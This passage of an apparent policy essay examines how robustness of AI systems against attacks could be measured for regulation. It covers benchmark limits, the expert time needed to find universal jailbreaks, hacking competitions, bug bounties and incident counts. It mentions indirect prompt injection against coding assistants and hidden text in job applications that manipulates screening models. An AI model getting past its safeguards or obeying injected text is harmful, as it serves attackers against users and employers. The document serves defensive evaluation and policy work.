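Wang and colleagues found that one improvement to an attack raised its success rate by more than 20 percentage points in the usual model-level tests, but by only about one point once they accounted for the car's memory. A defence that looks much better on the benchmark might also make little difference to the car, so the developer should repeat important comparisons on the whole system. A poor score refutes a claim that the model itself can withstand the attack, but it doesn't prove that the product is insecure, because a layered system like Facebook's may stop the attack before it reaches the model.

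Benchmarks become more relevant when researchers base them on attacks that people already use. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who built a filter to handle the suspicious words that spammers were deliberately misspelling. The filter still made mistakes, but it dealt with a common attack. A standards body could collect such examples from incident reports and add them to a test each year.

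### Measuring what an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues assume that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so a defence can only increase the resources an attacker needs. A regulator could measure the effort needed directly by asking experts to break a system and recording how long they take.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards against misuse by looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, and UKTN (2025) summarises the result as a roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to find one, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

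In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's researcher Xander Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. An attack success rate of 100% would not have shown this progress. Jailbreaks took about five hours for requests related to biological weapons and ten minutes for other harmful requests. General capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains to the work that companies put into safeguards.

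Expert time is harder to use as a legal threshold. The gap between five hours and ten minutes shows that a single figure for a model can hide a weak area, so a regulator would have to specify which harms the threshold covers. Results also depend on the experts, since a more skilled team, or the same team with better AI tools, will break an unchanged system sooner.

Luck also affects how long the experts take to succeed. If they have the same chance of success in every hour of work and succeed after seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true average time runs from about 2 to 277 hours. A threshold of five hours would mean little unless several teams repeated the search independently, and few teams are qualified to do so.

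Converting the search time into money makes it easier to compare with what an attacker stands to gain. At an assumed €200 an hour, a seven-hour search costs €1,400, which might deter a prankster but not a group prepared to spend five months on a theft. Only whoever finds the method pays this, because others can copy it almost for free until the developer fixes the problem.

### Competitions, bounties and incident counts

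Open competitions bring in more attackers than any regulator could hire. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites one in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. It also reports that attackers now have to do much more work because of developers' efforts. Both findings can be true because a large crowd can find many weaknesses even if each one takes longer to find.

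The number of successful attacks in a hacking competition is a poor metric on its own because it grows with the number of participants, the prize money and the length of the competition. Comparing systems is fairer if the same people attack all of them under the same rules. But participants, unlike real attackers, pursue the goals that win prizes and face no risk of arrest. One of the untested assumptions *Auto-ART* lists is that success in hacking competitions predicts what attackers can do to systems in use. Competitions also suit famous chatbots better than a small company's screening software, which might attract hardly any skilled attackers.

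A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a weakness. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bounties as a way for companies and researchers to work together. A bounty could also give a rough market price for an attack. If a company offers €50,000 for a year and nobody claims it, an attack may cost more than that to develop, but it may also be that nobody looked, that the rules excluded the easiest attacks, or that someone found a weakness and sold it to criminals for more. A regulator who treated fewer claims as a sign of better security would give companies a reason to offer less money and accept fewer reports. A bounty improves security only if the company acts on the reports, as Cline's delay showed.

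Incident rates measure harm in actual use, which is closest to what the law is meant to prevent. Clark and Hadfield suggested a metric of this kind for drones, but it also rises with the number of attacks. Deciding what to count is also difficult. In June 2026, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents added an entry, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), for a demonstration by security researchers. The monitor labels its entries as incidents or hazards, and a regulator who counted both together would treat a warning like an attack. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Cline attack, which affected thousands of computers.

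Many successful attacks never enter any database. An applicant who reaches a shortlist through hidden text in an application has no reason to report it, and the employer may never find out. A provider that searches its records carefully will discover more attacks than one that doesn't, and would look worse as a result. Even with perfect reporting, attacks are counted only after they cause harm, so the count can't help decide whether a new product should go on sale.

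*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, proposes combining the approaches. Before release, high-risk systems would undergo adaptive attacks and benchmark tests, and the results could support minimum robustness levels in certification and public purchasing. After release, organisations would log prompt injections, monitor the attack success rate and follow set procedures for incidents. That rate is hard to monitor because an operator can count only the attacks it recognises. The operator could estimate how many it misses by running harmless test attacks and checking how many appear in the logs. If 60 of 100 test attacks appear, the logs probably miss a good share of real attacks too, and perhaps a larger share if real attackers hide theirs better.
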